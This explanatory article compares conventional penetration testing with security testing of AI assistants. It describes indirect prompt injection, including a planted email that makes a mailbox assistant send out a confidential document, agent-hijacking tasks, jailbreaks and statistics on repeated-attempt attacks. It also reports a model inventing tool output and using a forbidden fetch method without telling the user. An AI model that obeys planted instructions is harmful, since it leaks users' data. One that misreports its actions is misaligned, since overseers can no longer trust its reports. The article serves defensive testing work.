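# How AI Security Testing Differs from Conventional Penetration Testing

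## What does a conventional penetration test assume?

A penetration test is a time-limited attack on a computer system, authorised by the system's owner. Testers break in where they can, then report the flaws they used and advise the owner on repairs. Unlike an automated scanner, which can report that a server may have a weakness, a penetration tester exploits the weakness to show what an intruder would gain from it. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) defines penetration testing as testing in which assessors "mimic real-world attacks" to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. The guide, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and better known as SP 800-115, is still a common reference for the practice. According to the guide, most tests look for combinations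 of flaws, because several weaknesses together can give an intruder more access than any one alone.

Some owners test their systems to find out how secure they are, and others because a rule obliges them to. The law requires US federal agencies, for whom Scarfone and colleagues wrote, to evaluate their security at least once a year. The testers may be employees or an outside firm. They may start with only a range of network addresses, or they may get much more help. NVISO's *Integrating Abuse Case Scenarios to Improve Authorization Testing* (2025) describes how owners often give testers accounts for several roles (administrator, approver, normal user) so that they can check what each role can reach.

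### The stages of a test

Scarfone and colleagues divide a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, before any attack, the owner and the testers agree on rules of engagement. This document sets out which systems are in scope and which are off limits, the testing hours, the permitted tools, how to handle captured data and what to do if something breaks. At a minimum, the test team leader and a senior manager of the organisation sign it.

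Discovery begins with reconnaissance, in which testers collect host names, staff names, open network ports and software version numbers. They then compare what they have found with databases of known vulnerabilities and with their own experience. In the attack phase, they try to exploit the possible vulnerabilities. A successful exploit confirms the flaw but often gives only partial access, in which case the testers return to discovery from their new position. Reporting continues throughout, in logs and interim notices, and ends with a document made up of findings, each of which describes a flaw, rates its risk and advises on repair. Once the owner has made the repairs, the testers may return to retest. Scarfone and colleagues say the team can verify a repair only with a "mirror copy" of the original test.

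Web application testers usually also use the Web Security Testing Guide (*WSTG*) from OWASP, a foundation that publishes free security guidance. The guide sorts tests into twelve categories, including authentication, authorisation, input validation and business logic. In the opening section, *Foreword by Eoin Keary*, Keary asks for a "consistent, repeatable and defined approach", which led to the guide's long numbered list of tests.

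A red team exercise differs from a penetration test, although vendors blur the two terms. A red team imitates a particular kind of adversary to learn how well the defenders cope. Scarfone and colleagues describe something close to this as covert testing, in which senior management knows about the test but the IT staff do not, and the testers work slowly to avoid notice. They examine what damage an intruder could do and may stop at an agreed level of access, leaving many flaws unfound. A penetration test more often takes place with the IT staff's knowledge and aims for a fuller list of flaws.

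### What the stages take for granted

A conventional penetration test makes seven assumptions. Testers seldom state them because the assumptions hold well enough for ordinary software, though each has exceptions that testers have known about for years.

Testers expect an exploit to work again on demand, so that a developer can follow the steps in the report and see the same failure. The trade outlet SC Media describes this as the assumption that the same input, submitted twice, gives the same output. Race conditions are the familiar exception. A program checks something and acts on it a moment later, and an attacker exploits the gap. *Common Security Issues in Financially-Oriented Web Applications* (Dalili, 2019), a guideline for penetration testers, lists simultaneous money transfers and purchases first. If two transfers arrive together, both may pass the balance check before either has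 reduced the balance. The attack can fail many times before it succeeds. Testers accept this partly because the cause does not change, and a developer can find the missing lock in the source code.

They also expect code and data to be separable. In SQL injection, the textbook web attack, an application pastes a user's text into a database command, and the database executes any commands the text contains. The standard remedy is to send the command and the user's value separately, so that the database never interprets the value as a command. The flaw exists because the application doesn't use a separation that the technology offers. No such separation exists when the target is a person. An employee who reads a fraudulent email takes in its facts and its requests together, and social engineering exploits this. The remedy Scarfone and colleagues have in mind for social engineering is awareness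 training, which does not remove the weakness as a patch would.

A conventional penetration test assumes that the tester can list a program's inputs and work through them. A web tester maps an application's pages, form fields and parameters and tries known kinds of bad value in each. OWASP's guide has separate tests for finding the entry points and for mapping the paths through the program. Working through the list lets the tester defend a claim about what the test covered, but it doesn't prove that the application is safe. Geer and Harthorne argued in *Penetration Testing* that such a test "can at most prove insecurity", because proving security would require a complete list of everything that might be wrong. Business logic, meaning the rules of the organisation's own process as the software carries them out, makes a complete list even harder to produce. OWASP's *Testing for business logic*,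 a chapter from an earlier edition of the guide, says that users can manipulate an application's process in an infinite number of combinations and that no scanner will find the resulting flaws.

Web testers usually examine one request at a time. They do much of the work through an intercepting proxy, a tool that sits between browser and server and lets them capture a request, alter it, resend it and read the response. Examining requests individually misses business-logic flaws. In one OWASP example, a customer starts a purchase, collects loyalty points for it and then cancels. If the points stay in the account, the application has a flaw, even though each request was legitimate on its own. NVISO reports that testers tend to overlook business-logic and access-control flaws because finding them takes manual effort.

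A conventional penetration test assumes that exploitation takes technical skill. Scarfone and colleagues say that penetration testers need extensive knowledge of networks and operating systems, advanced knowledge of exploits, and techniques for evading detection. They also say that a test should establish how sophisticated an attacker would have to be. A flaw that few people could exploit looks less urgent than one that anybody could. For social engineering, they instead ask for the ability to influence and persuade people and to stay composed under pressure.

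A conventional penetration test assumes that a finding breaks a stated security rule. Y-Security's *Introduction and Objectives*, a copy of the opening of OWASP's testing chapter, defines a security test as a methodical check on whether security controls are effective. A control implies a rule, such as that normal users may not open the administrator's page, and if one does, nobody disputes the finding. Rules about business logic may be unwritten, and a tester sometimes finds a behaviour before anyone has decided whether it is wrong. OWASP advises outside testers to use common sense and ask the business whether the application should allow the operation.

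Finally, testers assume they can confirm that a repair worked. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a position paper mainly from Carnegie Mellon University, observe that common vulnerabilities in ordinary software tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as a failure to sanitise input, and that small code changes often fix them. The tester can then repeat the attack and close the finding if it fails. But the paper also describes two flaws that nobody has been able to fully patch. Spectre is a class of vulnerabilities in the design of modern processors. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic, is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. In both cases, engineers block the exploits they know of, make attacks harder to carry out and add more layers of defence.

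### How a language-model product is built

In conventional testing, these exceptions turn up in different places, such as a race condition in the payment code, a gullible help desk employee, or a flaw in the processor. A product built on a language model can have many of them at once.

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can read the user's mailbox, search company documents and send mail. Employees sign in on a web page and type what they want. The assistant is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and generates a continuation piece by piece, usually choosing each piece partly at random. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so conventional software does that. Sinha and colleagues describe most AI systems this way, as one or more models inside many layers of traditional software.

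An employee asks the assistant to find a supplier's latest message and reply with the current price. The request then goes through these steps.

1. The software assembles the context window, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. It begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, normally hidden from the user. These might describe the assistant's job, list its tools and forbid it to disclose salaries. The employee's request follows.
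2. The model generates a short piece of structured text that names a tool, here the mailbox search, and supplies the search terms. The surrounding software recognises this as a call, runs the search with the employee's access rights and adds the supplier's message to the context window.
3. The model, now working from the longer text, generates a call to the document search. The software retrieves passages from the price list and adds those as well.
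4. The model writes a reply and generates a call to the tool that sends mail. The software sends it.

An agent is a product in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools. Developers may connect the tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to outside data and services. They may also add guardrails, which are filters or classifiers meant to block harmful text entering or leaving the model.

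By the last step, the context window holds text from the developer, the employee, the supplier and the price list's author, and the model reads it all as one stream. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by supplying text that the model follows against the instructions of the developer or the user. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the product, for instance to make the assistant ignore the rule about salaries. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in content that the model will read later, such as an email, a shared document or a web page. This attacker needs no account and may never see the product, and the victim is the employee who asked an innocent question. SC Media notes that data returned by a connected tool can also carry such instructions and alter what the model does for the rest of the session.

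A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce content its safety training is meant to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. People often use the term interchangeably with prompt injection, but a jailbreak overrides limits that the model's maker trained into it, whatever product it is used in, while prompt injection overrides the instructions of one product's developer or user. A single text can do both. But an injection that makes the assistant forward a contract to a stranger need not involve any content the model would refuse to write, since forwarding documents is part of the assistant's job.

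### An ordinary web test of the mailbox assistant

A competent tester following OWASP's guide would find plenty to check in this product. They would test the sign-in page for default passwords, weak lockout and ways around the second authentication factor, and confirm that sessions end when the employee logs out. They would take particular care over authorisation, changing the identifiers in requests to see whether one employee can open another's conversations, and examining how the product obtains and stores its permission to use the mailbox. The chat box is an input field like any other, so it gets the usual injection tests, including one for commands passed through to the mail server, which OWASP lists separately. If the web page displays the assistant's answers without cleaning them, script hidden in an email might run in the employee's browser, and an ordinary test for cross-site scripting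 could catch that. Finally, the tester would check error messages, encryption, file uploads and the programming interface behind the page.

An authorisation flaw in the mailbox assistant would expose the same emails as one in any other mail program, and changing the model would not fix it.

Suppose a stranger sends the employee an email that tells the assistant to find a confidential document and mail it to an outside address. Anyone may email the employee, the assistant has permission to read the message, the document search runs with the employee's own rights, and the outgoing mail uses a valid connection. No field contains a malformed value. If the model follows the email's instructions, it sends the document out even though every control on the tester's list has worked as designed. OWASP's guide includes a business-logic test for defences against misuse, which might lead an imaginative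 tester to this attack, but the attack doesn't appear in any of the guide's headings. OWASP covers such attacks in a separate list of risks for language-model applications.

The same test would not show whether a typed request can override the system prompt or extract its wording, whether a document in a shared folder can do what the email did, whether the guardrails stop any of these attacks, or whether the assistant will write something harmful when pressed. SC Media similarly says that standard tests cover authentication, data handling and programming interfaces but not attacks on the model. It goes too far in claiming that an AI model has no equivalent of "shell access", the command-line control of a machine that intruders traditionally seek. That may be true of a model that only answers questions, but whoever controls the mailbox assistant's output can read an employee's email and send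 messages in the employee's name, which is much of what an intruder would want from the account.

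## Why can an AI product not keep instructions apart from data?

When a stranger's email makes the mailbox assistant send out a confidential document, the attack closely resembles SQL injection, since in both cases a program acts on text that it should treat as data. Prompt injection so far lacks the complete remedy that SQL injection has, because language models and databases process text differently.

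### How a parameterised query removes the flaw

Many applications send commands to a database in a language called SQL. Suppose the company also has an ordinary web page where staff look up invoices by customer name. A careless developer might build it like this.

1. The developer writes most of the command in advance. It tells the database to find every invoice for a customer, and it ends with a pair of quotation marks and a gap between them for the name.
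2. An employee types a name. The application pastes the name into the gap and sends the whole line to the database.
3. The database parses the line, which means that it uses the grammar of SQL to work out which parts are commands and which are values. It treats whatever stands between the quotation marks as a value.
4. The database carries out the command.

If a web page inserts form input directly into an SQL command, a customer called O'Brien can break the page by accident. SQL uses the apostrophe as its quotation mark, so the database takes "O" as the whole name, tries to read "Brien" as part of the command and returns an error. An attacker can type SQL after the apostrophe instead. Nothing in the command shows that this text came from a form, so the database executes it with all the access the application has.

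In a parameterised query, the application sends the command with a placeholder where the name should go. The database parses the command first, then takes the name as a separate item and compares it with the names in its records. An apostrophe or a line of SQL in the name cannot change the command, because the parsing is already over, so the developer does not need a list of dangerous characters.

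### A planted instruction inside the mailbox assistant

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, which includes the stranger's message. The software adds the message to the context window between markers that identify it as tool output. It then converts the whole window, including the markers, into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The model uses that sequence to compute the probability of each possible next token. In the same calculation, the employee's request makes the opening words of a summary more probable and the stranger's instruction makes a call to the document search more probable. If the model generates the call, the software runs it without any record of which sentences led to it.

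Unlike the database, the model has no point at which it stops reading instructions and starts reading data. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) traces the problem to attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others, because attention treats instructions and untrusted data alike. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection attacks, that the same design makes models powerful, because it lets any text in the context window influence the next action.

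Users often want the text an AI assistant reads to influence what it does, whereas nobody who types a customer's name into a search box wants the database to execute it. An employee may ask the assistant to do whatever a colleague has requested in an email. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, a coding assistant should follow relevant instructions in a project's README, a file of notes that accompanies the code. A developer who somehow stopped the assistant from acting on anything in an email would also stop it from doing part of its job.

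A model can mistake data for instructions even without an attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up a simulated email client, told the model never to act on requests found in emails, and asked it only for a summary. One email, about a team-building event, asked the recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model sent one. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) reports that real failures often come from harmless text, such as to-do notes and formatting hints left in a document.

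### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone with less authority can trick it into using its authority for them. For example, a company's print service can read every file on the server. An employee who is not allowed to open the payroll file asks the service to print it. The service checks only whether it can read the file itself, so it prints the salaries. The fix is to make the service check whether the person asking is allowed to read the file.

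In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, because it only ever processes the next token. A database handles commands and data differently, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. Developers can screen for attacks, train the model to put instructions first or mark which text is data, but in his view these methods all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He says many people with web security experience assume prompt injection is a kind of SQL injection, which he calls dangerous because it leads them to expect the same kind of fix. He argues that testers should instead think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

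The repair to the print service does not work for the mailbox assistant. The document search already checks the employee's rights, and the employee is allowed to open the document. To block the request, the search would need information that it actually came from the stranger, which the model cannot reliably supply.

David C concludes that developers should make prompt injection less likely and less harmful, mainly by using ordinary code to limit what the system can do, and that language models may be unsuitable for some jobs. He fears a repeat of the years around 2010, when SQL injection peaked because websites had come to depend on databases before their developers learned to protect them. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the organisations that lost data in that decade.

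His argument from next-token prediction shows that nothing in the model guarantees the separation, but not how often a model will fail. That depends on training, which AI companies have put a lot of work into, and a model that predicts tokens can still learn to predict what a careful assistant would write. He therefore says only that there is "a good chance" the problem will never have a proper fix.

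### Authority tiers

AI companies train their models to rank text by where it comes from. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's document sets out six levels. If the mailbox assistant ran on an OpenAI model, its context window would divide up roughly as follows.

| Level | Source of the text | In the mailbox assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules | Refusing to help build weapons |
| System | OpenAI's adjustable rules and messages | Rules OpenAI adds for a type of product |
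| Developer | The company that builds the product | The system prompt, including the ban on disclosing salaries |
| User | The person using the product | The employee's typed request |
| Guideline | Defaults that context can override | The usual tone of a reply |
| No authority | Tool output, quoted text, attachments, the model's own earlier messages | The stranger's email, the price list |

The model should treat an instruction at the bottom level as information, unless someone at a higher level has delegated authority to it. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes a similar hierarchy of Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. These levels are not an industry standard. Damianakis and Psounis compared several companies' documents and found that the documents differ on how far a model should trust its own earlier messages.

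The model's developer trains it to respect these levels by rewarding answers that follow the higher authority when instructions conflict, which makes such answers more likely. This training carries over to new text to the extent that the text resembles the training examples, whereas an access check in ordinary code applies the same rule however a request is worded. OpenAI says its released models do not yet fully reflect its document, and Anthropic says much the same of Claude. OpenAI also warns that if a developer pastes in untrusted text without formatting that sets it apart, it may be "extremely difficult" for the model to distinguish that text from the developer's own instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such formatting as good practice but not a hard security boundary.

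*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) helps explain why the labels are weak. The researchers wrapped the same neutral web passages in each of the tags that mark system, user, tool and other text. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal state which tag surrounded a passage. Because only the tags differed, the classifier could learn only how each tag affected the model. When the researchers put text that sounded like a user inside a tool tag, the classifier mostly identified it as user text. The writing style, which an attacker controls, had outweighed the vendor's label.

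Ye and colleagues also measured the model's confusion about the source of the planted text in 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak secrets. The attempts succeeded 2 per cent of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70 per cent of the time where it was highest.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of failure in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The model may overlook a relevant instruction, rank the instructions wrongly, or rank them correctly in its reasoning and then produce an answer or a tool call that ignores the ranking. A tester therefore has to check what the assistant did, because its written reasoning may describe something else.

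### How well do models separate the two?

Zverev and colleagues proposed the first formal measure. They add a short extra task, which they call a probe, to a prompt in two places. In one version it stands among the instructions, where the model should carry it out, and in the other it stands in the data, where the model should merely process it. The separation score is the average difference between the two outputs:

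$$\mathrm{sep}(g)=\mathbb{E}\left[D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\;g(s+x,\,d)\big)\right]$$

Here *g* is the model, *s* the instructions, *d* the data and *x* the probe. *D* measures how much two sets of possible outputs differ, and the expectation averages over many examples. A model that simply joined its instructions and data would produce the same outputs in both cases and score zero.

Nobody can calculate this directly, because a model has too many possible outputs. The researchers therefore chose probes with a one-word answer that would almost never appear otherwise. In one example, the model has to classify a statement about a product launch as positive or negative, and the probe is the question "What is a group of crows called?" If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. The practical score covers only the cases in which the model answers the probe as an instruction,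 and is the share of those in which it leaves the same probe unanswered as data.

On 9,160 such items, nine models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 13 and 73 per cent when the researchers put the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. GPT-4 scored 21 per cent. A carefully worded warning raised its score to 95 per cent, but it still carried out hundreds of probes it should have left alone. GPT-4 had also helped to write the test items, which may have raised its score. Further training raised the average of the seven open models from about 38 to 96 per cent, but the share of probes they answered when they were supposed to fell from 68 to 50 per cent.

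Word matching can also overstate an attack's success. *SecOPD* (2026) notes that the telltale word may appear inside a longer word, or in a sentence where the model quotes the planted instruction without following it.

Newer models do much better, though unevenly. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions, running each scenario five times. On average, the models followed the system prompt over a conflicting user instruction in 84.6 per cent of cases. When the conflicting instruction was in a tool's output, they resisted it in 69.6 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all of these planted instructions, while the weakest model, a version of Qwen 3, resisted about 5 per cent. A model could also do well against conflicting user instructions but much worse against those in tool output, as one configuration of Grok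 4.20 did, scoring 93 per cent and 61 per cent respectively.

The perfect score is strong evidence against the claim that models cannot tell instructions from data at all. But the researchers, who work for the AI security company HiddenLayer, used a fixed set of planted texts. None of the texts came from an attacker who had studied that model and revised the attack after each failure. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human attackers routinely defeated models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

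A model can also score well on these tests while omitting information the user needs. It may resist an instruction in an email by treating it as part of the message's content or by leaving it out altogether, and *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) argues that existing tests count both as success. If an employee asks for a summary of an email in which a supplier requests an answer by Friday, an assistant that drops every sentence resembling a command will leave out the request.

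### What changes for the tester

For the mailbox assistant, a tester has to list everything that can enter the context window, including material that no user typed. Damianakis and Psounis list retrieved documents, web pages, uploaded files, messages from other agents, stored memories and the descriptions of tools that outside developers supply. An attacker might write to an email's body, subject line or attachment. Such attacks have worked outside the laboratory. Through EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, attackers could extract data without the victim clicking on anything.

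For each channel, a tester can plant a harmless instruction with an obvious result, like the question about crows, and then run the same request without it for comparison. If the instruction works, it shows that planted text can steer the model, but it is poor evidence that a damaging instruction would work. McCauley and colleagues found that models resisted planted instructions to change the language of a reply in only 46 per cent of cases, but resisted instructions to disclose details of another support ticket in 87 per cent. To report a data leak, a tester therefore has to demonstrate one, using dummy documents.

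Malicious text also has no distinctive syntax. A stray apostrophe can signal SQL injection because it has a special function in SQL, but "Please send me the latest price list" may be an honest request from a customer or a competitor's attempt to steal information. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

For the same reason, escaping the input does not fix the flaw. Escaping a character in SQL means adding a sign that makes the parser treat it as ordinary text, which works because the parser follows fixed rules. A language model has no such rules for English. Developers can put an email inside special tags and warn the model about it, which often helps. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, a detailed warning raised average resistance to planted instructions from 63 to 76 per cent. A tester can recommend these measures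 to make attacks harder, but should not close the finding because of them.

### How new is the problem?

Programs mixed code and data long before language models. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to include a script in a page, and the visitor's browser runs it. The browser, like a language model, receives the site's own code and the attacker's text in one stream. In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends a program more data than it has set aside room for, and the excess overwrites memory that controls what the program does next.

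Engineers found ways to restore the separation in both cases. A website can encode the characters that open a script, so that the browser displays them as text, and a processor can refuse to execute regions of memory that hold data. Zverev and colleagues note that all major operating systems adopted this second protection more than 20 years ago. Neither remedy is perfect, since developers still forget to encode text, and attackers learned to get around protected memory by reusing code already in it. But each provides a definite rule that a machine enforces, and language models do not yet have such a rule.

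Future models may be able to separate instructions from data. Zverev and colleagues think a solution will probably need a new architecture, though they acknowledge that their experiments cannot prove existing methods won't work. *ASIDE* (2025) tries to build the separation into the model itself and uses their test to measure it. David C is less hopeful. The disagreement matters a good deal for future products but has little effect on how a tester assesses a current one.

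Social engineering is the closer precedent. Employees, too, judge who is speaking partly by how a message sounds, which is why fraudsters imitate managers. Awareness training does not remove this weakness, so companies also require a second signature for large payments. The mailbox assistant combines the same weakness with an employee's access, and it may read every message a stranger sends. An employee who finds a request odd can phone the supposed sender and warn colleagues, but an attacker may be able to practise deceiving the assistant on the same model elsewhere, where failed attempts alert nobody at the company.

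## What does a finding mean if the attack works only some of the time?

A tester emails the mailbox assistant an instruction to send a dummy contract to an outside address. The tester then signs in as an employee and asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and the assistant sends the contract. The developer repeats every step and gets an ordinary summary. Both results can be genuine with a language model, whereas in a conventional test the developer might suspect that the tester had made a mistake.

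### Why the same email can produce different results

The software that runs a language model usually picks each token partly at random, a process called sampling. If the token that opens a call to the document search has a probability of 3 per cent, the model will call the search in about 3 runs in 100, and everything it generates afterwards depends on that choice. Developers adjust the randomness through a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should get identical answers.

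A language model often gives different answers to the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, describes sending a Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

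The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets zero, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A server groups many users' requests into batches, and the batch size affects how the chip divides up its additions. As the service gets busier or quieter, the last digits of the model's calculations change. This seldom matters, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks first.

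The same prompt can get different answers largely because other customers' traffic changes the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. Many engineers blame the chips, because parallel parts of a chip can finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that the same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gave exactly the same result each time. When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, 1,000 answers to the same prompt were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of the rewritten code took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. A tester who runs an open model on their own hardware can make the same change, but a tester of a commercial service usually can't.

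The context window can also differ between runs. New mail may have arrived, the document search may return different passages, or the software may have added the date or a note from an earlier conversation. The supplier may update the model, or the developer may reword the system prompt, without telling the tester. Some services use more than one model, so two runs a minute apart might test different ones. For example, Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document that accompanies the model, describes safety classifiers that can redirect a request to the older Opus 4.8.

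### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose the planted email works in a fraction *p* of runs, and the result of one run has no effect on the next. The email fails once with probability 1 − *p*, and fails in all of *n* runs with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 2 per cent, a tester who tries the email once will almost certainly miss the flaw. Fifty attempts give a 64 per cent chance of at least one success, and 200 attempts give 98 per cent. An attacker could make those 200 attempts by sending the email to 200 employees, and would need only one of their assistants to obey it.

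The same arithmetic limits what a tester can conclude from failure. An attack that works 9.5 per cent of the time will fail 30 times in a row about one time in 20. So 30 straight failures rule out only success rates above 9.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. As a shortcut, testers can divide three by the number of failed attempts to estimate the highest success rate still plausible. Ruling out a rate of 1 per cent takes about 300 straight failures.

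The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. That is a very good result, but if each scenario was tried only once, the true success rate on similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.3 per cent.

This limit applies only to attacks like those the tester tried. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discusses an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts. The shortcut would put the attacks' plausible success rate at 1 in 2,000 at most. He still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

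*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) shows how far the limit can mislead. The researchers tried a standard planted instruction on a Qwen model, once in each of 41 scenarios from IPI Arena, a public benchmark. The instruction never worked, which would suggest a success rate of no more than about 7 per cent. They then had the same model rewrite the instruction after each failure, with up to 529 attempts per scenario. The rewritten versions succeeded in 12 of the 41 scenarios, or 29 per cent.

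### What happens when attackers try again

Many benchmarks include only one attempt per scenario. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a test of how repeated attempts change the results. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how testers planted instructions for five malicious tasks in material that an agent would read. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to mailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. On average, the attacks worked in 57 per cent of single attempts. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rate of succeeding at least once was 80 per cent.

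With a rate of 57 per cent, the formula gives a near certainty of success within 25 attempts. The actual figure was lower because 57 per cent was an average over tasks that differed greatly in difficulty. If one planted email always works and another never does, their average success rate is 50 per cent. The formula then gives a 99.9 per cent chance of success within ten attempts, but the second email will never work, however many times it is tried.

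The same thing happens with newer models. The table compares published success rates with the formula's result for the same number of attempts. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol come from security writer Bruce Schneier's July 2026 post, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The tests for both models came from the security firm Gray Swan. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, which took them from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. The Haiku 5.5 figures come from Damianakis and Psounis, who used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks.

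| Model and test | First attempt | After more attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, AgentDojo | 4.1% | 6.2% after 529 | Over 99.9% |

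More attempts helped the attacker in every case, but always less than the formula would predict. Against Haiku 5.5 they hardly helped. The first attempt succeeded in 4 of 97 scenarios, and the longest search succeeded in 6. A tester can reasonably use the formula when running the same attack text repeatedly against one unchanged scenario. For anything broader, they need to measure the success rate at several numbers of attempts and report each scenario separately.

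Some scenarios may be impossible for any attacker because the agent can't carry out the malicious task even when it tries. Damianakis and Psounis checked for this by giving the Qwen model each malicious task 50 times as the user's own request. They note that most evaluations skip this step and assume that a perfect attacker would score 100 per cent.

The formula can also give too low a figure. An attacker who learns from each failure does better on later attempts, as the rewritten instructions did in IPI Arena. Attempts in a single conversation affect one another because the model reads its earlier refusals along with the new request. But the attacker's chances may fall if a security team notices the tenth email and blocks the eleventh.

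An attack's success rate in one kind of product is a poor guide to its rate in another. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. In a graphical interface, the success rate against the same model was 78.6 per cent, falling to 57.1 per cent with Anthropic's safeguards switched on.

Buyers may not find such figures for the model they use. VentureBeat compared documents from the spring of 2026 and found that Anthropic gave rates by number of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for attacks it already knew about, and Google and Meta gave no breakdown by attempts. Google has since begun to publish these rates. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's report on Gemini 4, in which the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 60 per cent of scenarios.

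"Attack success rate" is ambiguous. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and succeeds exactly once in each of 30 scenarios and never in the other 70. The attack succeeded in 3 per cent of attempts and in 30 per cent of scenarios, and a report could truthfully give either number as the success rate.

### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

To count successes, a tester needs a way to recognise one. For the mailbox assistant, the simplest is a program that checks the mail server's log for a message to the outside address with the dummy contract attached. AgentDojo uses similar programs to examine the state of the simulated mailbox or bank account after each run. Such checks are quick and consistent, but they detect only the kinds of success their programmers anticipated. If the assistant pastes the contract into the body of the message, a program that looks for an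 attachment will record a failure. The programs can also have bugs, and CAISI had to fix several bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios before using them.

The rule for counting an attack as successful can change the success rate considerably. Many scenarios in IPI Arena require the agent both to take the harmful action and to hide it from the user. If an assistant sent out the contract and then told the employee, the attack would not count as a success in those scenarios, even though the contract had been sent.

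A human reviewer can recognise an unexpected success and judge whether an employee would have noticed. But people are slow and get tired, and two reviewers may disagree over a partial success, such as a draft that the assistant prepared but did not send. Reviewers can also believe the assistant when its report is wrong or incomplete. Anthropic's review of Opus 5's training found cases in which the model had invented the output of programs it never ran. In another case, during internal use, a near-final version fetched a web page by a forbidden method and did not tell the user. Reviewers therefore need the log of tool calls, because if they read only the final reply, they could record a success that never happened or miss a real one.

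Testers often use another language model to judge thousands of attempts. It can assess things that a program cannot, such as whether a reply conceals what the assistant did, and it costs far less than a human. But it can misread a transcript, accept an assistant's false claim, or follow the planted instruction itself, since it has to read the same text. If the judge and the target are the same model, they may miss the same things. In the IPI Arena tests, one Qwen model attacked, defended, simulated the tools and judged the criteria that a program could not check.

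A safety filter may also stop a judge from answering. Damianakis and Psounis asked Claude Opus 5.5 to identify the techniques in successful attacks, and the provider's filter blocked 5.2 per cent of the requests. They compared the model's single answers with a reference set that one of them had helped to settle. Of the detailed labels the model gave, 89 per cent matched the reference set, and it found 87 per cent of the labels in that set. These figures concern the type of attack, not whether it worked, but they give some idea of how reliably a strong model reads such material.

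A judge's small errors matter most when successes are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attempts succeed, and the judge marks all of them correctly but also marks 2 per cent of the failures as successes. It will report 298 successes, of which 198 are false. A human can check those 298 in a day or two and remove the false ones. To estimate how many successes the judge missed, someone would also have to read a sample of the attempts it marked as failures.

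### What to write down

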